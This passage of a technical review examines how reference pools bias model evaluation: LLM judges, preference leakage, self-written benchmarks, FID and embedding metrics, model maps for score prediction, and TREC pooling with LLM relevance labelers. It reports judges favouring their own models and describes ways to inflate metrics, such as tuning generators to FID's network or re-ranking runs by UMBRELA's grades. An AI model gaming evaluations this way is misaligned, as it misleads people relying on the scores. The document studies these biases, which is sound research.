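labels without a judge. No unbiased method can do better if it draws the labeled items at random and doesn't model which items are hard. Dorner and colleagues then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the target's answers. In that case, the judge can at best double the value of the labels, which means saving half of them.

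Suppose the model under test answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. The judge then makes 10 mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers to find.

| Failures the judge misses | Right answers it rejects | ρ² | Value of 1,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.44 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 1,250 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.04 | 1,040 |

In the best case, the judge flags every failure, but half of the answers it flags are correct. The saving in this case approaches a factor of two only as the target approaches a perfect score. A judge that shares the target's errors belongs in the last row. It accepts the wrong answers that it would also have given, so its verdicts save almost nothing.

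The judge's agreement rate is 90% in all three rows, so it can't be used to tell which one applies. It also puts only a loose limit on the bias. A judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time, about the rate GPT-4 reached on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, could overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by the same amount.

On MMLU and MT-Bench, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

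The limit doesn't apply when the judge is more reliable at judging than the target is at the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the target, the maximum gain rises to a factor of four. A judge can be more reliable when the target is an older or cheaper model, when the judge has been specially trained to evaluate, or when checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, a judge can check a proposed factorization by multiplying the factors. The simple version of the theorem also doesn't cover sampling separately from easy and hard items, though in Dorner and colleagues' experiments this rarely raised the gain above a factor of two for the newest models.

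### Targets trained on a judge's answers

Developers often train models on text that stronger models wrote. If the same stronger model, or a related one, later judges the trained model, the trained model may score well because it has picked up the judge's habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*. It differs from family preference because the trained model can come from an unrelated family and come to resemble the judge through training.

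Their experiment used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B both as teachers and as judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from versions without earlier instruction training, because the data for that training could have contained other models' text. The judges then compared the resulting student models in pairs on the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

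The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds the average of its win rates from the two teachers. If its own teacher gives it a win rate of 60% and the other teacher gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. The table reports the average score over both students in a pair and both benchmarks.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
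|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect was large whenever Gemini was one of the judges and close to zero otherwise. One judge that strongly favors its own student is enough to make the score positive, so Gemini may account for most of the effect. The low scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't rule out leakage, because two judges with the same bias would give the same verdicts. The main experiment had no human ratings, so it shows that the judges' disagreements follow the training data, but not which judge is more accurate.

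The leakage score rose with the share of teacher-written text in the training data and was highest for the smallest student models. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn surface features such as format. If so, leakage would matter most for small models trained heavily on one teacher's output.

### Tests written by a model

A model that writes test questions can also favor itself by writing questions that suit it. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured this separately from bias in judging. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of several languages with little training data, including Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated every text into English. An independent translation metric scored the translations in one condition, and the model that had written the texts scored them in the other. The table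 shows how many places higher each model ranked among the three on its own test than it did on average on the other two models' tests.

| Model | Writes the test | Writes and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Models had a small advantage on tests they wrote and a larger one on tests they also judged. Most of GPT-4.1's gain was present when it only wrote the test, while most of Claude's appeared only when it also judged. When the models did both jobs, each ranked itself first on average.

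These figures somewhat overstate the distortion on any one test. If each model gains g places on its own test, the other two lose g/2 places each, so comparing a model's rank on its own test with its rank on the others' tests gives a gain of 1.5g.

One cause of the bias was that models avoided writing texts they couldn't translate. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts together with reference translations, the error score of the translations was 2.73, against 8.49 when it wrote the texts alone. For Claude, the scores were 3.89 and 4.07. Another cause was repetitive writing. About 22% of Gemini's texts repeated phrases heavily, and a model translated its own repetitive texts better than other models did. Choosing more varied texts reduced the bias, but not equally for all models.

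The effect wasn't universal. Gemini gained nothing on Kurdish, for which it probably had more training data. In widely used languages, all three models wrote more varied texts and translated almost perfectly, which left little bias to measure. *Silencer* (2025), which examined other tasks, found that some models did relatively badly on model-written benchmarks in general. A model can therefore score low on a test it wrote even though writing the test may have given it an advantage.

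Any advantage that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gained from drafting OpenTWBench's questions about everyday life was too small to see. The leaderboard marks the model's score as carrying a self-advantage, but before the questions were filtered by difficulty, it trailed Nemotron-Super-120B and Gemma-3-27B on them by less than two points. On the suite's other test, of national examination questions, it beat them by 1.1 and 10.4 points respectively. The two tests cover different knowledge, so a small advantage could still be hidden. The drafting model also had limited control, because it worked from human-written text and a separate judge checked every official answer against that text.

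## Embedding spaces and maps of models

Researchers use embeddings to score a model's outputs and to place whole models on a map. In both cases, the network that computes the embeddings is part of the reference pool, even if it never answers a question or judges an output. Replacing it can change a target model's result, just as replacing a judge can.

### Scoring images by distance

Generated images have no answer key, so developers usually compare a large set of them with a large set of real ones. The standard score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, describe the calculation:

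1. Pass both sets, typically 50,000 images each, through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the classes of the ImageNet dataset. Record 2,048 numbers, called features, for each image.
2. Summarize each set by its average features μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together.
3. With μ₁ and Σ₁ for the real images and μ₂ and Σ₂ for the generated ones, compute

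FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real images average 3 on that feature with a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5. A network whose features didn't capture that difference would give a distance of 0.

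Inception's features mostly distinguish ImageNet classes, and ImageNet has no class for people or faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that, on a dataset of portraits, FID was most sensitive to areas outside the face, including seat belts and bow ties.

They then drew 50,000 portraits from 250,000 made by one generator, choosing them to minimize FID. FID fell by 66%, from 5.30 to 1.78, with no clear visible improvement in the images. They also computed the Fréchet distance for the same selection with three other networks. It fell by 37% with ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, by 13% with SwAV, which learned without class labels, and by 4% with CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. Of these three, the drop was largest for the network whose training most resembled Inception's.

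Changing only the formula doesn't solve this. The Kernel Inception Distance uses Inception's features without assuming that they follow a bell curve, and the selection distorted its scores just as much.

### Generators that share features with the metric

A generator can benefit from this even when no one is trying to manipulate FID. Projected FastGAN learned to generate images using EfficientNet, a different network that had also been trained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2, a generator with roughly the same FID. Projected FastGAN's faces were more distorted, and it scored clearly worse on the distance computed with CLIP. Human raters in an earlier study had also preferred StyleGAN2's portraits.

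Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, directly measured the effect of tuning. They trained copies of one generator to minimize the Fréchet distance in different feature spaces. The table gives the distance of each copy's images from the ImageNet training images, divided by the distance of real photographs outside the training set. A value of 1 means the copy's images are as close to the training images as those photographs are.

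| Copy tuned on | Inception | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.98 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP2 | 4.60 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 |

Every tuned copy has the lowest value in its own network's column. By FID, the copy tuned on Inception is less than half as far from the training images as real photographs are (0.81 against 1.68). Yet in a vote with 17 participants, real photographs beat even the most preferred generator, which had an FID of 0.77.

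CLIP, which Yang and colleagues did not use for tuning, ranks the four tuned copies in the opposite order from Inception. Yang and colleagues also judged that copies tuned on newer networks drew objects better than the copy with the best FID. But CLIP is not a neutral measure, because it and SigLIP2 were both trained on images paired with text. That may be part of the reason the copy tuned on SigLIP2 comes first in CLIP's ranking.

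FID can improve while the images get visibly worse. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept a generator fixed and searched for one noise pattern to add to all its images. The noise was plainly visible, but it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. In a separate training run that minimized the Inception distance, this distance fell by 29.4% over 25,000 steps while the CLIP distance rose by 8.5%.

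### Replacements for FID

Yang and colleagues propose FDr⁶, the average of the ratios in the table and a ratio from a sixth network, ConvNeXt-v2. *FeaTok* (2026) uses it for its main results. With six networks, a generator gains less from matching any one of them, but the average gives most weight to the networks with the largest ratios. SigLIP2 and CLIP together account for two thirds of the untuned generator's score. Lower scores are better, and the copy tuned on SigLIP2 scores 5.85 against 6.63 for the copy tuned on MAE. A geometric mean of the same ratios would put the MAE copy ahead, with 4.5 against 5.2. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the value depends on the choice of networks and say it should not replace human evaluation.

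Developers who tune on some of the six networks can report the others separately. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) trains with SigLIP2, Inception and MAE and gives a separate average for ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP. This removes the direct effect of tuning, but the networks reported separately may still be related to those used for tuning. *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) accounts for this. One of its generators was trained on features derived from DINOv3, so it treats CLIP, rather than the related DINOv2, as the strictly independent check. When measured with either CLIP or DINOv2, a generator trained on features derived from Inception did worse than its FID suggested.

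Another option is to keep the Fréchet formula and replace Inception with DINOv2. According to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) recommended this because Inception's features agreed poorly with people's judgments of modern generators. *GPIC* (2026) found that different versions of DINOv2 gave different absolute scores but broadly agreed as evaluators, so scores are comparable only within one version.

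The generators in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) create images in the feature space of their encoder, which is DINOv2 by default. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, one of these generators, RAE-XL, scores worse than a generator called BAR-L on FID (1.16 to 1.01) but better on FDr⁶ (3.26 to 3.57). RAE-XL may score better on FDr⁶ because its images are better or because DINOv2 is one of the six networks FDr⁶ uses. None of these papers tests whether a DINOv2 distance favors generators built on DINOv2.

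Some disagreements between FID and image quality come from the reference photographs rather than the network. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, studied a case where running a generator for more steps improved a learned quality score but worsened FID. Two thirds of the rise in FID lay along one direction in feature space, from cluttered scenes towards simple ones. The generator's images were simpler than the reference photographs. The largest difference under DINOv2 was also roughly between cluttered and simple scenes, so changing the network might not remove this penalty, though changing the photographs could.

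For video, the choice of network affects how much different faults add to the distance. Lee and Kim examined clips with distortions that flickered from frame to frame. Directions related to flicker contributed less to the distance than directions related to the appearance of single frames with I3D, a network trained to recognize actions, but more with VideoMAE-v2.

### Text metrics without reference texts

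Many automatic text metrics compare a model's output with a human-written reference text. These texts are expensive, and for tasks like dialogue they are hard to define, as Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) note in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. A reference-free metric needs only the input and the output, but it still has a reference pool, which contains the model that computes the score.

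For example, the translation metric Prism-src computes the average log-probability that a translation model assigns to the translation, given the original. COMET-QE, another translation metric, turns the original and the translation into embeddings and applies a function trained to predict human ratings.

In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue that a reference-free metric is equivalent to a text generator. For any input, some output gets the highest possible score, and no system could outscore one that always found that output. A better translation would score lower because it differs from that output.

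One example is a German sentence saying that a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover. The German word for hangover also means tomcat. Prism-src gave a higher score to a translation in which the man has a powerful cat (−0.4) than to the correct human translation (−1.6). Overall, the human translations from German to English outscored only one competing system on Prism-src.

Deutsch and colleagues also searched for the outputs that each metric scored highest and used them in place of human reference texts. Systems whose outputs resembled these replacements got high scores from the original metric, with an average correlation of 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval, a metric for summaries.

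As with models that resemble an LLM judge, part of this correlation is legitimate, because better systems also produce output closer to a good translation. A sharper test is whether systems that resemble the favorite rank higher than people would rank them. Agrawal and colleagues tested this on Prism-src in 2021 and found no evidence that they do. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists even if that study did not find that it harmed the rankings.

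The low scores for human translations are stronger evidence, because the metric ranked machine-like text above text that is probably better. The problem was less severe for COMET-QE, which was trained on human ratings, including ratings of human translations.

Tuning can exploit any of these metrics. Deutsch and colleagues had a German-to-English model produce several candidate translations and kept the one COMET-QE scored highest. The resulting score was 38% above that of the best competition entry. Across their experiments, outputs selected this way often scored average or worse on metrics that use human reference texts. The study had no human ratings of these outputs.

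### Turning models into points

Embeddings can also represent the models themselves. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, use a map called the Data Kernel Perspective Space (DKPS) to predict benchmark scores:

1. Ask the reference models and the target the same questions.
2. Turn each answer into an embedding. For a multiple-choice question, this is a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others.
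3. Compute the distance between every two models i and k from the embeddings xᵢⱼ and xₖⱼ of their answers to each question j:

D(i, k) = √(Σ |xᵢⱼ − xₖⱼ|²), summed over the questions

4. Use multidimensional scaling to give each model a few coordinates that reproduce these distances as closely as possible. Helm, Johnson and Priebe normally keep eight.
5. Fit a regression that predicts the reference models' known scores from their coordinates, and apply it to the target.

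Two models that choose different options on 8 multiple-choice questions are a distance of √16 = 4 apart, whether or not either is right. The method uses correctness only in the last step, through the reference models' scores. This lets an evaluator use it when marking answers is expensive, but it also means two models can be far apart even if they perform equally well.

A map can use log-likelihoods instead of answers. Each model's position is then the list of log-probabilities it assigns to a shared collection of texts. This method removes the embedding network from the reference pool, but it requires access to the models' probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold.

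A third kind of map starts from a table of benchmark scores, with one row per model. Principal component analysis subtracts the average row, then finds the direction along which the models differ most, the next direction at right angles to it, and so on. A model's coordinates are its positions along the first few directions. The scores measure correctness but don't show how a model reached them, so two models that fail on different questions can land on the same point.

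These maps depend on the reference models in the same way, because classical multidimensional scaling of straight-line distances gives the same coordinates as principal component analysis of the lists used to compute those distances, apart from rotations and reflections. The reference models determine the center of the map and which directions it keeps, whether the lists hold embedded answers, log-probabilities or scores.

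### A new model on an old map

Suppose each model has two underlying measurements, and three reference models are at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0). They differ only in the first measurement, so a map with one axis describes them perfectly. A new model at (0, 3) has coordinate 0 on that axis, so the map places it on top of the middle model, although the two are farther apart than any two reference models. If the middle model scored 50% on a benchmark, the map predicts 50% for the new one too.

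The missing information is the residual distance, which is how far a model lies from the part of the space that the map can show:

residual distance = √(squared distance from the map's center − sum of squared coordinates on the map)

For the new model this is √(9 − 0) = 3, while for each reference model it is 0.

Refitting the map with the new model included changes the axis. The four models' average is now (0, 0.75). The squared deviations from it add up to 2 in the first measurement and 6.75 in the second, so a map with one axis keeps the second. The new model lies at 2.25 on this axis, and all three reference models lie at −0.75. The map now separates the new model from the reference models but no longer separates the reference models from each other. A regression fitted to the reference models can't relate position to score, because they all have the same position.

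In this example, the axis changes whenever the new model's second measurement exceeds about 1.63. DKPS resembles the refitted version because it includes the target when it computes the map. An unusual target can distort the map less with eight axes than with one, but it can still shift the reference models' positions and change the prediction.

A large residual distance suggests that the map leaves out much of what makes the target different. What counts as large depends on the pool, and an evaluator can get a baseline by leaving out each reference model in turn and measuring its residual on a map of the others. The residual still doesn't measure the error of a predicted score, because the second measurement might reflect writing style, which may have no effect on the benchmark. A prediction can also be inaccurate when the residual is small. A model at (5, 0) has a residual of 0, but it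 lies far beyond the reference models, so predicting its score requires extrapolation.

### Predicting benchmark scores from a map

Helm, Johnson and Priebe tested DKPS on up to 95 models and four tasks from a later version of HELM. They held out all the models from one developer, built the map with the other developers' models, and predicted the held-out models' scores. The table gives average absolute errors in percentage points for two of the tasks, legal questions and mathematics. The combined method takes a weighted average of the map's prediction and the target model's score on the questions it answered, with more weight on that score as the number of questions grows.

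| Method | Legal, 4 questions | Legal, 64 questions | Mathematics, 4 questions | Mathematics, 64 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the reference models | 9.3 | 9.3 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Target's score on the questions asked | 19.6 | 4.8 | 16.7 | 3.9 |
| DKPS | 6.8 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| Combined | 6.8 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 6.1 |

With four questions, the map was much more accurate than the target's own score. Part of this advantage doesn't require a map, since on the legal task even the average score of the reference models was far more accurate than the target's score on four questions. Helm, Johnson and Priebe report that the combined method did best in nearly all settings, but with 64 mathematics questions the target's own score was more accurate than both the map and the combined method.

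The choice of embedding network mattered only when there were few questions. On one mathematics subtask with a single question, the best of six networks had an error about 20% lower than the worst, but all six performed about equally well with 30 or more questions.

The choice of reference models mattered more. When Helm, Johnson and Priebe drew only 20 of them at random, the middle half of the errors on mathematics ranged from 7.8 to 20.1 points, and the largest was 42.7. They recommend a large and diverse pool of reference models.

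The mathematical guarantee is that, with enough reference models, the score of the one nearest the target on the map is a better estimate of the target's full score than the target's own score on a subset of the questions. The guarantee doesn't specify how many reference models are enough. It assumes that models close together on the map have similar scores, and that the reference models and the target come from the same distribution, which covers every region of the map. Under these assumptions, a large enough pool will contain a reference model close to any target. A new kind of model may not come from the same distribution as the older models in the pool, however many there are.

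In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) extended the method to models that answered different questions. Their Product Kernel Perspective Space (PKPS) compares every answer from one model with every answer from the other and gives more weight to pairs of answers to similar questions. They again held out all the models from one developer at a time. On 93 models and 18 HELM tasks, with one question per task, PKPS had an error of 13.7 points, against 17.1 for DKPS and 29.2 for the target's own score. With eight questions per task, the target's own score had a lower error than PKPS (9.2 against 10.9), and a combination of the two had the lowest error (7.3).

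The study also compares this map with the approach behind BenchPress, which uses only the table of scores. Both methods predicted a model's score on a task it had never attempted, with about half of the table filled in. With ten models, PKPS had an error of 12.0 points and the score-based method 13.9. With all 93, the errors were 10.4 and 10.5. On a second collection of 45 models and 16 tasks, PKPS still had a clearly lower error with every model included, at 7.0 points compared with 9.6. Using models' answers therefore seems to help most when there are few models to learn from, though the second collection shows that it can also help when there are more. The researchers hid scores at random, whereas which scores are missing from real tables depends on a model's developer, release date and expected performance.

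PKPS is guaranteed to do at least as well as DKPS once there are enough reference models. This guarantee doesn't specify how many is enough either, and it also assumes that the target comes from the same distribution as the reference models.

A prediction that copies or averages reference scores can't exceed the best of them. If the best reference model scores 80%, a target that would score 95% is predicted to score at most 80%. Helm, Johnson and Priebe acknowledge this limit for frontier models but point out that most evaluators test weaker models or small modifications. Their experiments used linear regression, which can predict scores above the best reference score but isn't covered by the guarantee. When the target had answered some of a task's questions, PKPS averaged the scores of the five nearest reference models, so on its own it couldn't predict a score above the best reference score.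 For tasks the target had never attempted, PKPS first adjusted the scores for each model's overall level, so its predictions could exceed that limit.

Holding out a developer's models tests predictions for an unfamiliar developer, but competing models of similar age and strength remain in the pool. Neither study tested predictions of newer models from older ones or stronger models from weaker ones. Regressions on shortened benchmarks did badly in tests of that kind. The 95 models in the first study include no reasoning models. Neither study compared its map with one built from log-likelihoods or reported whether prediction errors were larger for targets with a large residual distance.

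## Search evaluation with pooled documents and model-made labels

Researchers in search evaluation have long asked whether a tool built from older systems works for newer ones. They compare search systems on a test collection, which contains documents, topics that people might search for, and judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. In the first collections, people judged every document for every topic. The collections of TREC (the Text REtrieval Conference), an annual series of workshops that began in 1992, are far too large for that.

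TREC's solution is pooling. Each participating system produces a run, which is a ranked list of documents for each topic. The organizers merge the top documents from many runs, often the top 100 from each, and human assessors judge only those. Every other document counts as irrelevant. The systems that supplied the documents are the reference pool, although search researchers use the word "pool" for the documents themselves.

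Suppose the assessors found 10 relevant documents for a topic. A system that contributed to the pool has 5 of them in its first ten results, so its precision at ten is 0.5. A later system has 6 relevant documents in its first ten, but 3 of those were never judged and count as not relevant. Its measured precision is therefore 0.3, lower than the old system's, although it is the better system. If it had contributed to the pool, it would have scored 0.6. The old system's precision would have stayed the same, but its recall at ten would have fallen from 5 of 10 known relevant documents to 5 of 13.

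A 2020 presentation at CLEF, a similar series of workshops, calls a collection fair if it has no bias against the systems that helped build it, and reusable if it is fair to other systems too. The collection in the example is fair but not reusable.

### Leaving out what only one system found

Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, simulated a system from outside the pool by removing the relevant documents that only one run had contributed and then scoring that run again. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, call this the "leave out uniques" test and report that scores changed by an average of 0.5% on one of Zobel's collections and 2.2% on another, about as much as they change with different assessors. According to a summary by TREC, Zobel's study found that the judgments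 were incomplete but not biased against outside systems, and that their quality depended on the pool's depth and diversity.

Organizations often submit several similar runs, and when two of them find the same documents, each can hide the other's dependence on the pool. Buckley and colleagues therefore used a stricter version of the test, which removes the documents that only one organization contributed. The average change was 0.8% for TREC-8, a collection from 1999, but 6.3% and 8.0% for two cross-language collections, where few groups had worked on some of the languages. The held-out test of OpenTWBench did not include this precaution.

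In 2005, TREC built AQUAINT, a collection of about a million news articles. Its pool held the top 55 documents per topic from each of 50 runs. For one of these runs, the company Sabir Research wrote its queries using documents that assessors had judged relevant to the same topics in an older collection. The run scored only slightly better than the median, but about 405 of the 2,750 documents it contributed were relevant and came from no other run. Without those documents, its mean average precision, which rewards finding many relevant documents and ranking them high, fell from 0.266 to 0.202, so AQUAINT would have underrated the run by about a quarter if Sabir had stayed out of the pool.

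Buckley and colleagues traced this to the words in the topics' titles. Most systems rank documents that contain those words first. A larger collection has more such documents, and if the pool's depth stays the same, they fill the pool and leave out relevant documents that use other words. On average, a title word appeared in about 72% of AQUAINT's known relevant documents, compared with 59% in the older collection for the same topics. Sabir's run had retrieved more of the documents that the other runs missed.

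The test exposed this bias only because one unusual system took part. On a TREC collection of 25 million web pages from the same year, the average change was 3.9%, although a title word appeared in about 90% of the known relevant documents. All the contributing runs favored documents with title words, so removing any one organization's finds made little difference. A leave-one-out test measures how much one system differs from the rest of the pool, so it can't detect a bias that all the systems share.

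Buckley and colleagues had only circumstantial evidence of bias in the web collection. Soboroff (2007) provides some support from the following year, when TREC's assessors also judged a random sample of further documents. The systems ranked somewhat differently under those judgments than under the pool.

### Old pools and neural search systems

Neural search systems can match documents to a topic by meaning, so they may find relevant documents that word-matching systems never contributed to the pool. Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* and found that pools built only from traditional systems can bias the evaluation of neural ones.

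Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) used new human judgments on the TREC-8 collection to test the question in their title, *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* The original TREC-8 pool held the top 100 documents from each of 71 runs, including some manual runs, in which people had helped with the searches. The researchers ran three neural systems and two versions of BM25, a traditional word-matching method, on the same 50 topics. They then pooled the top 50 documents from these five runs and from 52 old runs that had not contributed to the original pool. This produced 3,842 documents that nobody had judged. Assessors who didn't know which system had found which document judged only 158 (4%) of them relevant.

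The researchers then ranked all 134 runs with and without the new judgments. For mean average precision, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.993, so about 30 of the 8,911 pairs of runs changed order. Alone, the correlation is weak evidence about neural systems, because only 396 of the pairs include one. The individual ranks of the three neural systems are better evidence. One moved from 52nd to 51st place, another from 85th to 84th, and the third stayed at 96th.

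However, the researchers had trained these systems on another collection and did not adapt them, and two of the three did worse than plain BM25. A better neural system might have found more new documents. Voorhees and colleagues reply that it would also have to rank many of them above the known relevant documents on many topics, which they consider unlikely. In their experiment, no run found more than 23 new relevant documents, or about one for every two topics.

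They also tested whether neural systems could have replaced the people behind the manual runs. Of the original 4,728 relevant documents, 1,131 had come only from manual runs. New pools from the neural systems and the previously unused automatic runs recovered fewer than 100 of these. Even so, the ranking of systems hardly changed without the missing documents (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.982), partly because the manual runs were so far ahead that they stayed on top.

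The study by Yilmaz and colleagues doesn't contradict this result, because that study examined shallow pools. TREC-8 had deep pools from diverse and effective runs, and its assessors judged an average of about 1,700 documents per topic. AQUAINT's pool was diverse too, but diversity alone was not enough with a shallower pool and a collection twice as large.

### Replacing the assessors with a language model

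A language model can label documents cheaply enough to cover everything a new system retrieves. Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, tried this with 11 search systems on four datasets, using GPT-4.1 as the labeler. They first imitated the old procedure by leaving out each family of systems in turn and marking as irrelevant any document that only that family had found. This reversed the order of 10 pairs of systems on one dataset, 8 on another, 1 on the third and none on the fourth. Labeling the missing documents removed all 19 errors, but this was probably guaranteed because the study appears to have defined errors by comparison with the ranking under the full set of GPT-4.1 labels.

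Human labels are a more demanding standard. Nelson and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels with human labels using nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that gives relevant documents more credit the higher they rank. Between 78% and 91% of pairs of search systems came out in the same order with both sets of labels. About three quarters of the disagreements were between systems that couldn't be reliably separated using the human labels either. Agreement was lowest on a biomedical dataset. When they replaced GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on that dataset, 27% of the labels changed and 11% of the pairs changed order. Labeling every document therefore makes the results depend on the labeler instead of on which search systems contributed documents.

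Labelers can also share a bias. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and Zuccon (2026) found that language models consistently overrate passages that don't meet the searcher's need, and that a passage's length and surface wording can sway their ratings. Overrating wouldn't change the ranking of systems if it affected them all equally, but sensitivity to length could favor a system that tends to retrieve long passages.

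### Agreement inflated by weak systems

The best-known labeler is UMBRELA, an open-source tool that prompts a language model to grade how well a passage answers a query. In 2024, the organizers of a TREC task compared UMBRELA with human assessors and concluded that it could replace them. Rankings of 75 systems based on UMBRELA's labels and on human labels had a Kendall correlation of 0.89.

Clarke and Dietz (2024) dispute this conclusion in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. When they kept only the 20 systems that people had rated best, the correlation fell to 0.51. Weak systems are easy to tell from good ones, so including many of them raises the correlation even if the labeler can't tell the best ones apart.

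Counting the pairs shows how this happens. The 75 systems form 2,775 pairs, and a correlation of 0.89 means that UMBRELA and the assessors disagree about which system is better in about 153 of them. About 47 of those disagreements are among the 190 pairs formed by the top 20 systems. They therefore disagree on 24% of the pairs within the top 20 and 4% of all other pairs. The 24% figure is the relevant one for a researcher who wants to show that a new system beats the best existing ones.

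Some of the drop may be noise. Assessors had judged only 27 of the task's 301 queries, and the best systems are often close together, so a second group of assessors might also have disagreed with the first about the top 20. The 0.51 does show that the 0.89 is weak evidence about the best systems, but without a comparison between two groups of assessors, it doesn't show that UMBRELA is a poor labeler. Agreement doesn't always fall like this. *DoGMaTiQ*, which generates questions and answers for grading written reports, found nearly the same correlation on a subset of high-priority systems as on the full set.

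### Search systems that contain their own labeler

Search systems often use a re-ranker, a model that reorders the first results by predicted relevance. Clarke and Dietz argue that a relevance labeler does essentially the same job. Supporting this, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used eight re-rankers as labelers in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, and in about 40% of cases the re-rankers agreed with human assessors at least as well as UMBRELA did. The re-rankers also tended to favor their own rankings and those of re-rankers in the same family, much as LLM judges can favor models in their own family.

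If the two jobs are the same, a developer can build the labeler into the search system. A team that included Clarke did this deliberately in the 2024 TREC task. It collected documents from 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade and compare the documents with a published prompt that differed from UMBRELA's. The resulting run ranked 5th under UMBRELA and 28th under human assessment, so a developer can gain this advantage without using the exact labeler.

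Dietz and colleagues simulated what would happen if every participant did something similar. They re-ranked the documents in each run by UMBRELA's grades, breaking ties by the original order. This improved the systems as measured by human labels, so developers have a good reason to do it. When the researchers scored the re-ranked runs with the same UMBRELA grades, the share of pairs among the top 60 systems on which UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed rose from 8% to 18%. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on nDCG with UMBRELA's grades, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

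The scores are high because UMBRELA sorts each run's documents by the same grades used to score them, so their order is perfect by those grades. A run loses points only if it lacks highly graded documents that other runs found. The score therefore no longer measures how well a system orders the documents it retrieves.

The table gives the Kendall correlation between UMBRELA's ranking of the systems and the human ranking. The figures come from both papers, which use the same data.

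| Systems | Original runs | Re-ranked with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Re-ranking reduced agreement much more among the top 60 systems than among the top 20, where agreement was already low. Sorting every run by the same grades also makes the systems more alike, and chance can more easily reverse the order of closer scores, so part of the rise from 8% to 18% may be noise. The correlation among the top five was −0.40, but five systems form only 10 pairs, 7 of which were in opposite orders.

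The inflated scores are stronger evidence of harm. A score above 0.95 suggests that a system has almost no room to improve, while scores based on human labels show plenty. A later system that ordered documents better than UMBRELA would lose points wherever its order differed from UMBRELA's. Soboroff (2025), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, describes this as setting the labeling model "as a ceiling on performance".

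The simulation is an extreme case, since every system used the exact grades it was later scored against. But *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) also found that search systems based on language models scored higher when language models had made the relevance judgments.

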